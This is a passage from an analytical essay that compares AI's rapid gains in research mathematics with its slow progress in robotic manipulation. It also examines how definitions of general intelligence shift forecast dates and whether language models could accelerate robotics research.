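Events in 2026 were a fairly good test of these views. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best AI solved about 5% of them when the set came out in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026 and then solved the only problem no AI had yet solved, and that Epoch AI declared the set saturated. Yet in its first test on real robot arms, the same model failed half the time to stand three bottles upright.

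Better reasoning seems to help little with this kind of task. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), language models steered a simulated arm through kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The best model completed 5.5% of the tasks, and several completed none. More time to reason made no major difference for Anthropic's models and often hurt the others. It helped far more to provide a small cursor that the model could move over the picture to find out what an object was and how far away it was. This raised one model's success on a set of ten tasks from 6% to 32%. Without the cursor, the model could work out what to do with the plate but couldn't locate it precisely.

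A machine therefore does not have to master perception and movement before it can reason at a high level, at least about mathematics. GPT-6 Astra became far better than most people at research mathematics while still far below expert level at handling objects, without passing through Moravec's second and third generations. His picture of AI progress as a rising flood has held up better than his generations, since the water has covered theorem proving and has only begun to reach hand-eye coordination.

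A defender of the embodiment argument can still reasonably reply that language models learned from text written by people with bodies. A model may correctly predict that a wet spoon will slip because some of the many people who have dropped one wrote about it. Its reasoning could therefore rest indirectly on human perception and action. If so, it should be weakest where people have never put their knowledge into words, such as in handling objects.

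The mathematics result doesn't refute Narayanan either. Mathematics is the sort of closed field where he expected AI to do well, because it has fixed rules and a program can check many answers automatically. The comparison also uses two problems that researchers picked because they were interesting, so one more pair of this kind can't show that the paradox holds for tasks in general.

His claim that the paradox predicts nothing is harder to accept in full. In December 2024 Erdil used his own version of it to forecast that AI would automate abstract mathematics, software engineering and parts of management sooner than the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. He expected teachers and pharmacists to be less protected than those workers because their jobs, though done in person, need little dexterity. The order looks right so far for mathematics and software. But language models were already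 improving quickly at both in 2024 while robots struggled, so someone could have made the same forecast without the evolutionary argument, by extending the trend.

Comparing physical skills with each other is more revealing, because the evolutionary explanation makes a distinct prediction about them. By Moravec's chronology, animals have walked on land for about 370 million years, while apes have existed for only about 30 million, and escaping predators has always mattered for survival. Getting around should therefore be harder for robots than delicate finger work, but it is easier. Rivière and Denain found autonomous robots delivering food in several cities and inspecting remote infrastructure, while most handling and assembly tasks remained in the lab.

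The ease of practising explains this order better, because simulation works well for walking but, as Goldberg pointed out, poorly for grasping. A simulated robot can fall over a million times in an afternoon, and a program can check a million attempted solutions to an equation, but nobody can yet give a robot that much practice at picking up a soapy spoon. If practice is what matters, robots could improve abruptly at any skill, however old, once somebody finds an easy way for them to practise it.

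### How the definition changes the date

Forecasts of general intelligence depend heavily on how forecasters define it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. This excludes jobs such as plumbing. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records.

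The Metaculus question about the "first general AI system" requires one system to pass a long conversation test, score well on exams and programming problems, and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from written instructions. On 26 July 2026, the forecast of about 1,900 people was October 2032, while the forecast for a separate question about "weakly general AI", which involves no robot, was August 2028.

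| Definition | Physical task? | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | No | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | No | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | No | 2050, if before 2100 |

The definition that includes a robot has a date about 15 years before either of the Institute's. If physical skill were the main obstacle, it should have the latest date. But the Institute sets a much higher standard, because its AI has to beat nearly all professionals in every occupation on a long list. The Metaculus robot only has to build one car, so a success rate too low for a factory might be enough. The panels also differ, and Metaculus may attract people who expect rapid progress.

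The condition attached to the Institute's dates makes them look earlier than they are. With an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, and half of that chance before 2050, the typical expert's probability for 2050 is only about

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

On the other hand, the Institute itself says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

Metaculus forecasters expect general intelligence four years later under the definition that includes a robot than under the one that doesn't. The other requirements differ too, so it is unclear how much of the delay is due to the robot. By February, robots had managed only parts of furniture assembly, so 2032 seems optimistic for a robot to assemble the car. The forecasters may expect a sudden improvement, or they may be paying less attention to the robot requirement than to the exams.

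The choice of definition hardly matters for Byrnes, because he expects a single algorithm to learn both office work and housework, but it matters to anyone who thinks the two kinds of skill can develop separately. If AI could do every desk job by 2035 and every household chore by 2050, someone who counts only mental work would say general intelligence arrived in 2035, and someone who includes housework would say 2050, even though they agree about what AI could do and when.

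### Whether software AI could speed up robotics

Those fifteen years would be much shorter if the AI doing the desk jobs were also good at robotics research. So far, the link between better chatbots and better robots is weak. Michael points out that robot models usually contain small, older vision-language models, with 3 billion parameters in π0 and 7 billion in Figure's Helix.

She thinks this could change once general-purpose models become capable enough. They might control robots, most likely by giving instructions to smaller models that handle the movement. They might also find better ways to train those smaller models. Robotics could then improve much faster than its past record suggests, because it would no longer depend on people recording demonstrations.

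There are early signs of both. Berman and colleagues gave language models a graphics chip and four hours to train a program that controls a robot's legs. The newer models were clearly better at this. They were also good at writing such programs directly, and some of these programs kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test measured. But no model got a humanoid up from the floor, and when the four-legged robot could start on its back, one of the stronger models never got it to stand.

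Speed is another problem for direct control. Steering a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the language models in the study produced one every two and a half to five seconds. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the model generated each command, but a real robot would have fallen over in that time. An arm bolted to a table won't fall over between commands, so slow control is more practical for picking up a spoon than for walking to the drawer.

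Language models work better as supervisors of a specialised model. On tasks that were new to the specialised model, the strongest language models were better at noticing that a movement was about to go wrong than at working out the right movement.

How much all this could speed up robotics depends on how much of the work has to happen in the real world. If p is the share of development time that goes into physical trials, and AI makes the rest s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

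1 ÷ (p + (1 − p) ÷ s)

If AI did the software work 100 times as fast but physical trials took up 70% of development time, robotics as a whole would advance only 1.4 times as fast. If good simulations cut that share to 10%, it would advance about nine times as fast. An AI that writes excellent code but can't replace the trials would therefore change little, which may be why coding agents haven't yet transformed the field. Michael thinks ordinary training on more demonstrations might reach human-level skill first, in which case help from other AI would hardly matter.

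Even a perfect robot program would need a body, and bodies don't improve the way chips do. Brooks says chips became cheap because engineers could halve the number of electrons that represent a 1 or a 0 about 22 times, a factor of 4 million, and the circuits still worked. A robot arm that lifts a pan needs a minimum amount of metal and motor, and he guesses that present machines are at most four times as large as they have to be. AI could still design better hands or run the factories that make them, but somebody would have to build those factories first.

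Turning a demonstration into a product also takes time. Brooks first rode in a self-driving Waymo car on a freeway in 2012, and 13 years later the service still covered only parts of a handful of American cities. Narayanan says new technology in general faces this delay, which he thinks gives society time to adapt. Benjie Holson, who set the Robot Olympics, told Scientific American that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six years away. He had not expected even a demonstration of useful work in a home so soon, but he still expects making it reliable to take years.
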